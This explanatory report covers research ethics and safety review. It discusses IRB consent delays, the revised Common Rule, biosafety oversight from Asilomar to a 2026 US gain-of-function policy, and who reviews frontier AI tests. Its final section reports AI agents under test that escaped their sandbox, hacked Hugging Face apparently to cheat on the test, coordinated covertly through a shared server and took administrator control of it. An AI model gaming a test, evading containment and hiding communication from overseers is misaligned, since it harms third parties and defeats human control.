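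Whitney and Schneider chose a trial that clearly mattered. Between 1985 and 1987, ISIS-2 tested aspirin and streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, on about 17,200 people who had just had heart attacks. Together the drugs reduced deaths from heart and blood vessel disease over five weeks by 42 percent. In Britain, a doctor could enrol a patient after little more than mentioning the study, while in the United States the patient had to sign a 1,750-word form. Britain recruited about 6,000 patients and the United States 400.

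Rory Collins, one of the trial's leaders, had already blamed the American consent rules for at least a few thousand unnecessary deaths worldwide. Whitney and Schneider turned his reasoning into a formula that multiplies four numbers to estimate the American deaths.

| Input | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who could benefit | 19,633 a month | 760,000 Americans entered hospital with heart attacks in 1987, and about 31 percent of such patients were suitable for the treatment |
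| Reduction in deaths | 5.6 per 100 patients treated | The results of the trial |
| Delay | 8 months | A comparison of American and British recruitment |
| Increase in use | 75 percent of suitable patients | Use rose from under 1 percent before the trial to 76 percent by 1998 |

The product is about 6,597. Whitney and Schneider's published answer was 6,538, presumably because they rounded the inputs only for printing.

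The estimated delay is based on recruitment rates. The trial enrolled about 510 patients a month, of whom 12 were American and 177 British. If the United States had also enrolled 177, the monthly total would have been about 675, and the trial would have finished in a little over 25 months instead of 33.5. Collins had assumed a delay of six months, which would reduce the estimate to about 4,900 deaths. If Americans had joined at the British rate per head of population, the trial would have finished about 20 months sooner, and the same formula gives about 16,500 deaths.

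The delay is also the weakest part of the argument. The eight-month estimate holds only if American hospitals would have recruited as many patients as British ones under the same consent rules. They may have recruited so few for other reasons, such as rival trials or less interest in the question. Whitney and Schneider acknowledged that they could not prove how much of the delay the rules had caused. The formula also leaves out the possibility that other evidence would have persuaded doctors in the meantime.

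Hunter instead objects that researchers owe patients informed consent whether or not a committee enforces it, so the time spent obtaining it should not be attributed to regulation. He is right that some delay for consent is justified, but it is less obvious that a patient having a heart attack needs a 1,750-word consent form.

He also warns against generalising from a successful treatment, because delaying one that turns out not to work causes no deaths. And he argues that review hardly reduces the total amount of research, because scientists do other useful work while they wait. But even if scientists complete just as many studies each year, adding two months to every study means each discovery reaches patients two months later. In New South Wales in 2012, the average application spent 77 days in review, 45 with the committee and 32 with the researchers.

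*Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* (Pearce, 2026) argued that ethics delays cause far more deaths than they prevent. Min-Fu Tsan replied that Pearce had no data showing that boards delay trials. Pearce's answer, *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"* (2026), cited a study in which the median time from the first planning call to a central board's approval was 216 days. Researchers probably spent part of that time preparing the application, so the board was not responsible for the whole delay. He had better evidence in an experiment called the "real-time IRB", which showed that most of the wait at one board was avoidable by cutting its turnaround from 63 days to about 19.

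Delaying a very successful trial by a few months can plausibly lead to thousands of deaths. But few trials are as successful as ISIS-2, and nobody has calculated the deaths caused by delays across a representative sample of research, including the trials that failed.

### Why boards grow stricter

Board members who want to avoid blame have a reason to ask for one more change before approving a trial. If a volunteer dies in a trial they approved, her family can sue, the press can report her death, and the government may suspend research at the whole university, as it did at Johns Hopkins after Ellen Roche died in 2001. If they instead hold up a good trial for a year, some patients may die for lack of the treatment, but their families will never know that it could have been ready in time.

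*Rethinking ethical reflexivity and oversight in health research through an ecosystem approach* describes a workshop whose participants traced a similar bias to the scandals that led to the committees. Committees learned to guard against abuse, but may overlook the harm done when research never happens. Pearce illustrates this by imagining that a terrorist infects a board's members with a fatal disease, and he expects they would then start meeting more than once a month.

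Whitney puts most of the blame on people outside the boards. According to a review of his book by the blog Astral Codex Ten, he thinks lawyers, regulators, members of Congress, reporters and hospital administrators have trapped board members in a system that none of them designed. The review also suggests that the stricter oversight since the 1990s has prevented fewer than ten deaths a decade while causing tens of thousands, though nobody has counted either.

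Boards also face pressure to approve. Universities want the grants, and commercial boards want to keep their clients. A board can satisfy both pressures by approving nearly everything after demanding a lot of paperwork, since a longer consent form may protect the institution in court and a refusal would cost it money. The veterans study fits this explanation quite well, since 42 of the 43 sites let it go ahead and most of their demands concerned wording.

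In the checklist case, Gawande's article drew attention to the harm that caution could do. Until then, OHRP had heard from a reader who thought the researchers had broken the rules, but the patients who might later catch infections did not know the dispute affected them.

### Interviews and surveys

In *Ethical Imperialism* (2010), the historian Zachary Schrag argued that officials wrote the rules with medical and psychological experiments in mind, then imposed them on social scientists without properly consulting them. The 1981 regulation exempted many surveys and interviews, but universities often reviewed them anyway. In 2006 the American Association of University Professors described a board that told a linguist who wanted to study a people with no written language to have them read and sign a consent form.

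Schrag objects to more than silly demands like this one. A medical researcher should avoid harming a subject, but a historian or political scientist may properly ask an official about a massacre and publish an answer that ruins him. A board that tried to minimise the official's risk would be protecting the wrong person. Schrag also thinks that board members often know too little about these fields, and that nobody had shown that interviewers were doing enough harm to justify reviewing their work in advance.

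Some interviews are dangerous. A leaked transcript could get an informant arrested or let a violent husband find out where his wife is living. Checking how the researcher stores names and recordings might prevent such harm and would take much less work than a full review.

Schneider goes further and wants to abolish the boards. In *The Censor's Hand* (2015), he argued that their design makes good decisions unlikely. Members judge subjects outside their expertise, using vague principles and no published precedents, and researchers who think a decision is wrong have no proper way to appeal. He also considers it censorship to make scholars get permission before asking people questions.

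Whitney shares much of this criticism, and is most concerned about patients who die "while better treatments are still in development". His examples include the trial of oxygen levels in premature babies. While it was delayed, doctors knew less about how to save these babies from respiratory failure, blindness and death.

Many of these faults could be fixed without abolishing the boards. For instance, boards could publish their decisions, and universities could let researchers appeal them. Abolition would remove a check on people like Chester Southam, who injected patients with cancer cells without telling them. The complaints about interviews and checklists are a better argument for excusing low-risk work from review than for abolishing the boards, and excusing such work is roughly what the government tried next.

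### Did the revised Common Rule save time?

*Requirements and special considerations for drug trials with children across six jurisdictions* recounts that the Department of Health and Human Services and 15 other agencies issued a revised Common Rule in January 2017. Most of it took effect in 2018, and institutions had to comply from January 2019. *Getting Interdisciplinary Teams into the Field* lists five main changes: the agencies removed some activities from review entirely, widened the exemptions, reduced continuing review, added to what consent forms must contain, and required most studies conducted at several American sites to use a single board.

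Oral history and journalism about particular people no longer count as research under the rule. The wider exemptions should save researchers time on harmless work, but there seems to be no good measurement of how much. The agencies left universities free to demand more than the rule requires.

There is more evidence about using a single board for all of a study's sites. The NIH began requiring this in 2018, and the Common Rule's requirement followed in 2020, according to *Ten years of Central IRB review for an NIH-funded large clinical trial*. A research team would no longer have to get approval from 43 boards in turn.

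Hospitals were reluctant to give up their own reviews. Green, Goodman and colleagues (2023) reported in *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* on a workshop of 63 outside participants, including board staff and regulators. They said many institutions still asked for a second application and checked it almost as thoroughly as before. A hospital has some reason to do this, since it remains responsible for patients' safety and must confirm that it has the nurses and equipment. But some repeated the whole legal assessment. The lead researcher's team also had to relay messages between the board and every site, often without the necessary money or training.

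*ACTIV trials*, an account of American trials of COVID-19 treatments, reports that many sites also added local reviews during the pandemic, even though a single board was in charge. In October 2020 the government allowed an exception to the single-board requirement, but the researchers had already set up their procedures.

*Perspectives of Researchers and Research Team Members Regarding Their Experience with sIRBs* surveyed people working on NIH-funded studies, and 84 percent agreed that trials at several sites benefit from a single review board. But more than 90 percent had experienced delays, and 47 percent reported more administrative work. The extra work was more common where the local institution required its own application. We cannot tell from these answers whether separate boards would have been even slower.

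Comparisons of approval times give mixed results on whether central review is faster. In *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials*, the first approval under a shared board took 11 months, but approval at each later hospital took only about one month. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* found a median of 138 days for central review and 50 for local review, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. A central board may save more work once a study is running. The University of Alabama at Birmingham reports that central review made amendments and continuing reviews easier to handle in a network of dental practices.

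Single boards therefore seem most useful for long trials at many hospitals. They help less with research that qualifies for expedited review, which most institutions approve in under two weeks. Participants in the study by Green, Goodman and colleagues thought that arranging a single board for this kind of research often took more work than getting separate approval from every site.

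## How has review worked when an experiment endangers people outside it?

Biologists have reviewed experiments for danger to outsiders since the mid-1970s, mostly through local committees working under national rules. Nobody has shown that any of the systems used since then prevented an accident. The national rules started strict and loosened within a few years, as evidence showed that ordinary genetic engineering was much safer than people had feared. Since 2011 the debate has been about a narrower group of experiments that could make a dangerous germ worse. In July 2026 the United States issued a policy banning federal funding for them.

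### The scientists' moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in rodents, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who worked on tumour viruses at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, phoned Berg to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped and started living in people. Berg did not know, and he put off that part of the work.

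Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published an easy way to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Many laboratories could soon make this "recombinant DNA", so Berg's restraint was no longer enough. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The signatories could not enforce this moratorium, but researchers seem to have followed it.

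About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide what should replace the moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments. Most were biologists, but a few lawyers, including Alexander Capron, came too and warned the scientists that they could be sued if their organisms hurt anyone. The meeting agreed that most experiments could resume if the precautions matched the risk. These precautions could be physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, or biological. Roy Curtiss, a geneticist in Alabama, spent more than a year breeding a strain of *E. coli* that needed nutrients absent from the gut, so that it would die if somebody swallowed it.

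Asilomar had obvious faults as a way to decide what risks the public should run. Nearly everyone with a say wanted to do these experiments, and the organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. But the scientists had stopped before anyone was hurt, unlike the researchers in Brooklyn and Tuskegee.

### Rules that loosened

The NIH turned the recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one with airlocks, and prohibited several kinds of experiment, including work with the most dangerous pathogens. A national body, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, advised the NIH on the rules and on hard cases. Local committees, now called institutional biosafety committees (IBCs), checked that each laboratory had the containment its experiments needed. The NIH made the guidelines a condition of its funding,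 which was also how IRBs had spread, so they bound only institutions with NIH money. Many companies followed them voluntarily.

In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and asked a group of residents to study it. After months of hearings, the residents recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions, and the city passed an ordinance to that effect in February 1977. This is one of the few cases in which people who lived near an experiment, or at least their local government, decided whether to accept the risk.

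Meanwhile, researchers were testing whether the danger was real. Volunteers swallowed the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and it disappeared from their guts within days. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that adding foreign DNA to this weakened strain was very unlikely to make it cause an epidemic. NIH scientists then put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The viral DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself.

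The NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and several more times over the next few years, until most routine experiments needed little more than good laboratory practice. It also let the local committees make more of the decisions. Each of these institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) must now have at least five members, including at least two with no other tie to the institution. The national committee later reviewed gene therapy, including the trial in which Jesse Gelsinger died.

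This went much faster than the revision of the Common Rule. The guidelines were a condition of NIH grants, so one agency could change them without getting 15 others to agree. Experiments could also test the original worry. A laboratory can find out whether a bacterium survives in the gut, but it has no similar test for whether a terrorist will read a paper.

### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. In 2011 two teams with NIH funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, showed how it might come to spread between people by experimenting on ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier's team gave the virus three mutations and then passed it from ferret to ferret ten times, after which it could spread through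 the air between neighbouring cages. Kawaoka's team made a hybrid of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic flu virus, and it also spread through the air. None of the ferrets that caught either virus through the air died.

The teams had already received their grants and done the experiments when the government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether journals should publish the papers. In December 2011 the board advised leaving out the methods and the exact mutations. Its members feared that somebody would use the papers to make the virus, or that more laboratories would start working with it and one would have an accident. The researchers replied that health officials needed to know the mutations to watch for them in wild birds and poultry. Withholding the details was also hard because nobody had a system for sharing them only with scientists who needed them.

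Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing the papers in full. The American board reviewed revised versions in March and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained afterwards that officials had picked speakers who would produce that result. Both papers came out in full that year.

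Review had come too late to do much good. Fouchier had described his main result at a conference in September 2011, and the viruses were already in two laboratories' freezers. A refusal to publish could have slowed the spread of the method but could not have prevented an escape during the work. Flu researchers stopped similar experiments for about a year. Yandell writes in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the government issued new rules in February 2013, a month after the halt ended.

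The government had already told federal agencies in March 2012 to look through their research for "dual use research of concern", meaning work whose results someone could readily misuse. That policy covered 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. A companion policy in the Federal Register (2014) added review by the universities and other institutions doing the work, since they were "most familiar" with it. Every later policy has kept some version of these two levels of review, local and federal.

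### The funding pause and the frameworks of 2017 and 2024

In the summer of 2014 the CDC admitted to two accidents. One of its laboratories had sent out anthrax bacteria without properly killing them, possibly exposing dozens of workers. Another had contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with H5N1 and shipped it to poultry researchers. Nobody fell ill. In October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more dangerous in mammals. It also asked researchers who already had funding for such experiments to pause them.

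The pause lasted until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for deciding which of these experiments to fund. A departmental committee would consider whether the benefits justified the risks and whether researchers could answer the same question more safely. The framework covered only pathogens likely to be both highly contagious and highly virulent after the experiment. The committee reviewed only a few projects in its first five years, and the department did not disclose its members.

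Covid made the definition look too narrow. Because it had spread so widely, an advisory board proposed reviewing work on pathogens with low death rates as well (Zimmer and Mueller (2022)). The pandemic also drew attention to an NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that had passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for work on bat coronaviruses. The NIH had decided that the framework did not apply, but it had required EcoHealth to report at once if a modified virus grew much better than the original. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to do this after one modified virus made mice sicker. EcoHealth said it had reported the result in 2018. The NIH also said the viruses in the experiment were too different from the Covid virus to have become it. Whether or not EcoHealth reported on time, the NIH relied on it to disclose what had happened in a laboratory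 in China.

In May 2024 the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy announced a single policy to replace those of 2012, 2014 and 2017. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that it would have sent more studies to special review, though fewer than an earlier proposal that many scientists disliked. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had campaigned for tighter control, gave it an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer than the old rules, but he was disappointed by how little the public would learn about the experiments. COGR, an association of research universities, objected that it "vastly expands" the pathogens and experiments needing review. Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH official, told a Senate committee that each American policy had been a reaction to the threat people saw at the time, though none was hasty.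 She thought the resulting system was arguably the most rigorous in the world (Wolinetz (2024)).

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that required officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service (2025) pointed out that this left it unclear which rules applied in the meantime. In June NIH (2025) announced that it would end or suspend support for research that met the order's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. Grantees had less than two weeks to report any such research the agency had missed, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. The replacement policy came out almost eleven months late.

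### The policy of July 2026

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) abandons the list of pathogens and covers any biological agent that can cause harm. It bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes, if the result could have serious consequences for society:

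- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life;
- disrupting useful immune responses to it, or making a vaccine less effective;
- making it resist useful drugs or other measures against it, or helping it evade detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it infects;
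- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

Suppose a microbiologist wants to grow tuberculosis bacteria with a new antibiotic to find out which mutations let them survive, so that hospitals can test patients for those mutations. Her experiment would produce bacteria that resist a useful drug, the third outcome on the list. Whether the government can fund the experiment depends on what would happen if the bacteria escaped. The policy lists a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system as one example of a serious consequence. She could argue that an escape would not have consequences like that, because tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors have other drugs for it. A reviewer could reply that resistant tuberculosis is already a serious problem.

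Before applying for a grant, a researcher must state in writing whether the work is, or could become, dangerous gain-of-function research. An official at her university then certifies that the application is truthful. If she answers no to both and the funding agency agrees, the application proceeds like any other.

If she says the work has the potential, she needs help from a local review entity, a committee of at least five people with enough life sciences expertise to review such research. Members must have no conflict of interest. The policy encourages universities to include local residents and members of the IBC but does not require it, so a committee could consist entirely of biologists. An IRB could not consist entirely of scientists, even though its main job is to protect the people inside the experiment.

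She and the local committee write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If the agency is interested in funding the project, she and the committee prepare a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. In her case, the plan might be to substitute a disabled strain that cannot cause disease, much as Curtiss did with *E. coli*. The papers then go to a single national body of officials and outside experts, in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. It should make a recommendation within 90 days where feasible, or 30 in an emergency or an urgent national security matter. The agency makes the final funding decision.

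In principle, the national body checks that a project is not in the banned category, and it cannot approve one that is. The text is confusing on this point because it says that some research should not happen "in any circumstance", but a footnote says that possible benefits for vaccines and treatments should be weighed against the harm. If this weighing is part of the definition of dangerous research, a useful enough experiment might not count as dangerous; otherwise, the benefits should not affect whether an experiment is banned.

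The serious consequences can also include an "information hazard", meaning harm that someone could do with what the research reveals. An IRB working under the Common Rule is supposed to leave that kind of long-range effect out of its decision.

Once the work is funded, the local committee checks it at least once a year. If the microbiologist finds that her experiment may have become the banned kind, for example because the disabled strain has unexpectedly regained its ability to cause disease, she must stop immediately and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours. The national body may audit up to 25 percent of negative attestations each year, chosen at random. A researcher who wrongly answered no would therefore have at most about a one in four chance of being audited in a given year, and possibly much less, because the policy sets no minimum.

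A researcher or institution that breaks the policy can lose its current federal funding and be barred from new life sciences funding for up to five years. These penalties apply both to deliberately false attestations and to failing to "recognize and report" dangerous work that nobody had expected. Agencies must also write their grants so that breaking the policy could expose a university to a suit under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

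### What the policy leaves out

The ban covers only federal funding. A university that takes federal life sciences funding must look for dangerous work paid for by others and report it once a year, but the policy only encourages the university to stop it. A company with no federal funding does not have to report anything, though staying out of the system could hurt its chances of getting federal money later. The policy says stopping all such research would take a new law. Senator Rand Paul has repeatedly introduced bills for independent oversight, and the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists independent federal review and a ban among the options for Congress.

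Purely computational work is also exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. A researcher can use software to design a more contagious virus, and the ban applies only if the proposal includes plans to make it. The exemption allows harmless modelling, but a finished design could give a hostile laboratory most of what it needs. The White House is to convene a group to monitor developments that involve both biology and AI.

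Reports disagree about when the policy takes effect, partly because it is dated 20 July but the government released it on 28 July. The national body is due within 90 days. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in *Science*, gives the deadline as 26 October, which is 90 days from the release. Agencies have 120 days to issue guidance. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November as the expected start of the policy, which fits 120 days from the earlier date. However, the policy's introduction gives agencies 180 days for what seems to be the same guidance, which would put the deadline in January 2027. Universities have 180 days to set up their committees.

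The NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice issued on the day of the release, kept all flagged projects on hold until the agency set its own requirements. It seems to be the NIH's latest notice on carrying out the policy. By early December the 120 days had run out by either count, and it was still unclear how researchers could restart suspended projects.

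### A new policy for ordinary laboratory work

The NIH has also proposed replacing the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. In August 2026 it published a draft biosafety policy and invited comments until 19 October. The policy would cover laboratory research on anything biological that might endanger human health, including germs and toxins that nobody has genetically modified, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026). An institution with any NIH funding would have to apply the policy to all such research, whoever funded it. The policy would take effect six months after the NIH publishes a final version.

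The draft would reduce IBCs' work on safer experiments. One or a few members could approve certain classes of research for the whole committee, as one IRB member can with an expedited study. The current guidelines do not allow this. A comparison table from NIH (2026) also shows that institutions would no longer have to tell the agency about minor incidents, such as a laboratory animal bite that needs only first aid. They would still have to report infections, releases that could affect the community, and any incident in the two highest levels of containment.

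Institutions would have to post every incident report on their public websites, even those the NIH did not need to see. At present, people can get the reports the NIH holds through a freedom of information request. Since June 2025, IBCs have had to publish their meeting minutes. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported this change as a response to the lack of any formal system for warning the public about laboratory leaks.

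### Too much control or too little?

Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the July policy is meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). She adds that researchers often cannot predict the result of an experiment, which is why they do it. The penalties make the problem worse, since a careful university may tell its scientists to avoid anything that could be mistaken for banned work. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should invest in facilities and training to make such research safe instead of risking a ban on useful work.

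The suspensions under the 2025 order suggest that these fears are reasonable. About half of the 40 projects the NIH stopped involved tuberculosis, which few people expect to cause a sudden pandemic. Some of the others studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses, according to 虎嗅网.

Lipsitch wants stricter control but worries about the same wording. He told the *Science* reporter that the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how officials carry it out. It could be too permissive because so much depends on the researcher's first answer, and the biologists most confident about their own safety may be the least likely to ask for a review. A scientist who sincerely believes that her virus could never cause serious harm can answer no, and the national body will then see the project only if the university or the agency disagrees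 with her, or if the national body happens to audit the project.

Going back to a list of pathogens would make the rules clearer, but the 2012 policy's list of 15 included no coronaviruses. A definition based on risk can cover a pathogen that nobody thought to list, but every microbiologist has to interpret it. The national body could reduce the uncertainty by publishing its reasons, so that researchers could see how it had treated similar experiments. It must report on its recommendations every year and name its members, which is more than the 2017 committee did, but it can withhold details for security or commercial confidentiality.

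The new "independent third-party review body" may also be less independent than its name suggests, because the funding agencies will set it up and can decide against its advice. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH's director, has nevertheless argued that these agencies will no longer judge their own work.

### Has any of this prevented an accident?

No known epidemic has come from a recombinant organism made under the NIH guidelines or from the modified bird flu viruses. This would be strong evidence that review worked only if we knew that an epidemic had been likely without it. For most recombinant DNA work, the tests of the 1970s suggest that an epidemic was unlikely, and none is known to have occurred after the NIH relaxed the rules.

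For rarer and worse accidents, a clean safety record is even weaker evidence that review works. If there were a 1 percent chance each year of a laboratory starting an epidemic without review, the chance of avoiding one for 50 years would be about 61 percent. If review halved the annual risk, that chance would rise to about 78 percent. Fifty years without such an epidemic would be likely either way, so they would hardly show whether review worked.

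Some accidents have reached the public. The flu virus that spread around the world in 1977 was nearly identical to strains from the 1950s, and it probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. In 2004 workers at a Beijing laboratory caught SARS, apparently because someone had not properly killed the virus, and one worker's mother died of it. Whether Covid also came from a laboratory is still in dispute. These outbreaks show that the danger is real, but not that American review failed, because none of them began in the United States.

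The Beijing accident and the CDC's mistake with anthrax had much the same cause: people thought they had killed a germ when they had not. A committee judging whether an experiment is worth its risks would probably have approved both projects, since nobody was trying to make anything more dangerous. Inspections, training and tests to confirm that samples were dead would have helped more. The 2026 policy concentrates on unusual experiments and leaves most of this safety work to the IBCs and to separate rules for the most dangerous pathogens.

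Those separate rules have the force of law, but institutions still break them. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in the laboratory. The law required the university to report the infection to the CDC, but it did so only after an outside watchdog group found out a year later. The CDC then suspended the university's research on dangerous pathogens, and the university later paid a $1 million fine.

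Review has changed how people do experiments. Without Asilomar, Curtiss probably would not have bred his fragile bacteria, which are safer because they die outside the laboratory. But nobody knows how many accidents such precautions have prevented. Infections among laboratory workers and failures of containment would be easier to study than epidemics because they are much more common. If the NIH adopts its draft, researchers could count the published incidents and compare laboratories doing similar work. They would have to interpret the counts carefully, because a laboratory that reports many incidents may just be more honest about them.

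## Who reviews dangerous AI tests and training runs now?

AI companies mostly review their own dangerous tests and training runs. As of early December 2026, no American, British or European law makes a company get permission before it trains a large model or tests one for dangerous abilities. Outsiders examine models too, but usually in the last days before release and with whatever access the company grants.

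In July 2026, during a test at OpenAI, models got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model that did most of this was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a pre-release review would not have covered it.

| Reviewer | When it looks | What it sees | Can it say no? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own safety committees | When company policy calls for it, above all before release | Potentially everything | Executives usually decide; OpenAI's board committee can delay a release |
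| State of California | At release, and periodically for models in internal use | Published policies and summaries of risk assessments | No, but it can sue a company that breaks the rules |
| European Commission | Around the time a model goes on the market, and afterwards | The company's safety reports, and more if it asks | Not in advance, but it can order a model off the market |
| US government, under an order of June 2026 | Up to 30 days before release | The model, if the company offers it | No |
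| British AI Security Institute | Usually shortly before release | The model, if the company offers it | No |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI (outside evaluators working inside the company) | During training and internal use | What OpenAI agrees to show them | No |

### Inside the companies

Each leading AI company has a safety framework, a written policy on which abilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them and what protections a model with those abilities needs. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. The companies wrote these policies themselves and can change them.

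At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of the company's own safety leaders assesses what frontier models can do and whether the safeguards are good enough. The group then makes recommendations to the company's leaders, according to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the group. In 2024, OpenAI gave that committee the power to delay a release.

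The advisory group has less power than an IRB because OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, and its members all come from inside the company. But an internal committee can know much more, because OpenAI's safety staff can examine the model and the test results directly, while an IRB relies on the researcher's written protocol.

Each company also decides for itself whether to begin a training run. In November 2026, Anthropic put off its next large run without being ordered to.

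### Laws in California and Europe

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. This last duty covers unreleased models, but the office only receives the summaries and does not approve anything. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of the law.

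Companies must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. The law defines this narrowly, mostly as events that kill or injure someone, or catastrophes that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report it.

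The European Union's AI Act goes further. A company must notify the European Commission when training a model takes, or will take, more than 10^25 computing operations. The company must then assess and reduce the model's "systemic risks", which include help with weapons and loss of human control. A code of practice published in 2025 explains how to comply. Companies that sign it assess risks while a model is still in development and give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model around the time of its launch. They must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

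Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, impose fines, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. No other outside reviewer in the table has such strong legal powers. But the Commission uses them after a company puts a model on the European market, and they probably do not cover a prototype that never leaves the laboratory.

### Government testers

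On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites companies to let the government examine an advanced model for 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that the order does not require licensing or preclearance, and that the scheme could miss important models if their developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the problem.

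The order also focuses on hacking. Whether it covers a model is to depend on classified tests of the model's cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at breaking into computers might therefore not be covered.

The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. So officials can sometimes get a model withdrawn, even though no law requires a company to ask their permission first.

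The United States already had an institute for this work, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to receive major new models before and after release. These agreements did not cover all frontier companies or require anyone to publish the results. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests new models by agreement with the companies and has no power to block them.

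Private groups test models too, including METR, a non-profit that began as the Alignment Research Center team that tested GPT-4. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the group takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it free access to their models. It has tested some models after release without the developer's help, including two from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

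Outside testers often have little time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects examples from the companies' and testers' own reports. The British institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, seven days before Anthropic launched it. METR had two weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Ethics committees often take longer, even though their work is mostly reading and the AI testers had to run experiments.

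### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test. The company was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the more capable prototype, could find and exploit software flaws, and staff had turned off some safeguards for the test. The models worked as agents in an environment that OpenAI called "highly isolated" in its first public statement (OpenAI, 2026).

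Nobody had asked the agents to attack a real company. They apparently did so to cheat on the test. OpenAI concluded that they had broken into Hugging Face because it might hold the answers.

Similar trouble had begun two months earlier, during training. On 8 May an agent received a task it could not finish without the internet, and tried unsuccessfully to break out of its environment. Within days, agents were leaving messages for one another on a shared server, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed the messages and some of the forbidden connections around that time.

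On 27 June a security alarm led staff to one of the hacking tests. The responders found that agents were using the shared server to communicate and to reach other systems, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity crashed the server. Investigators discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it, and OpenAI rebuilt it with tighter restrictions. The company resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

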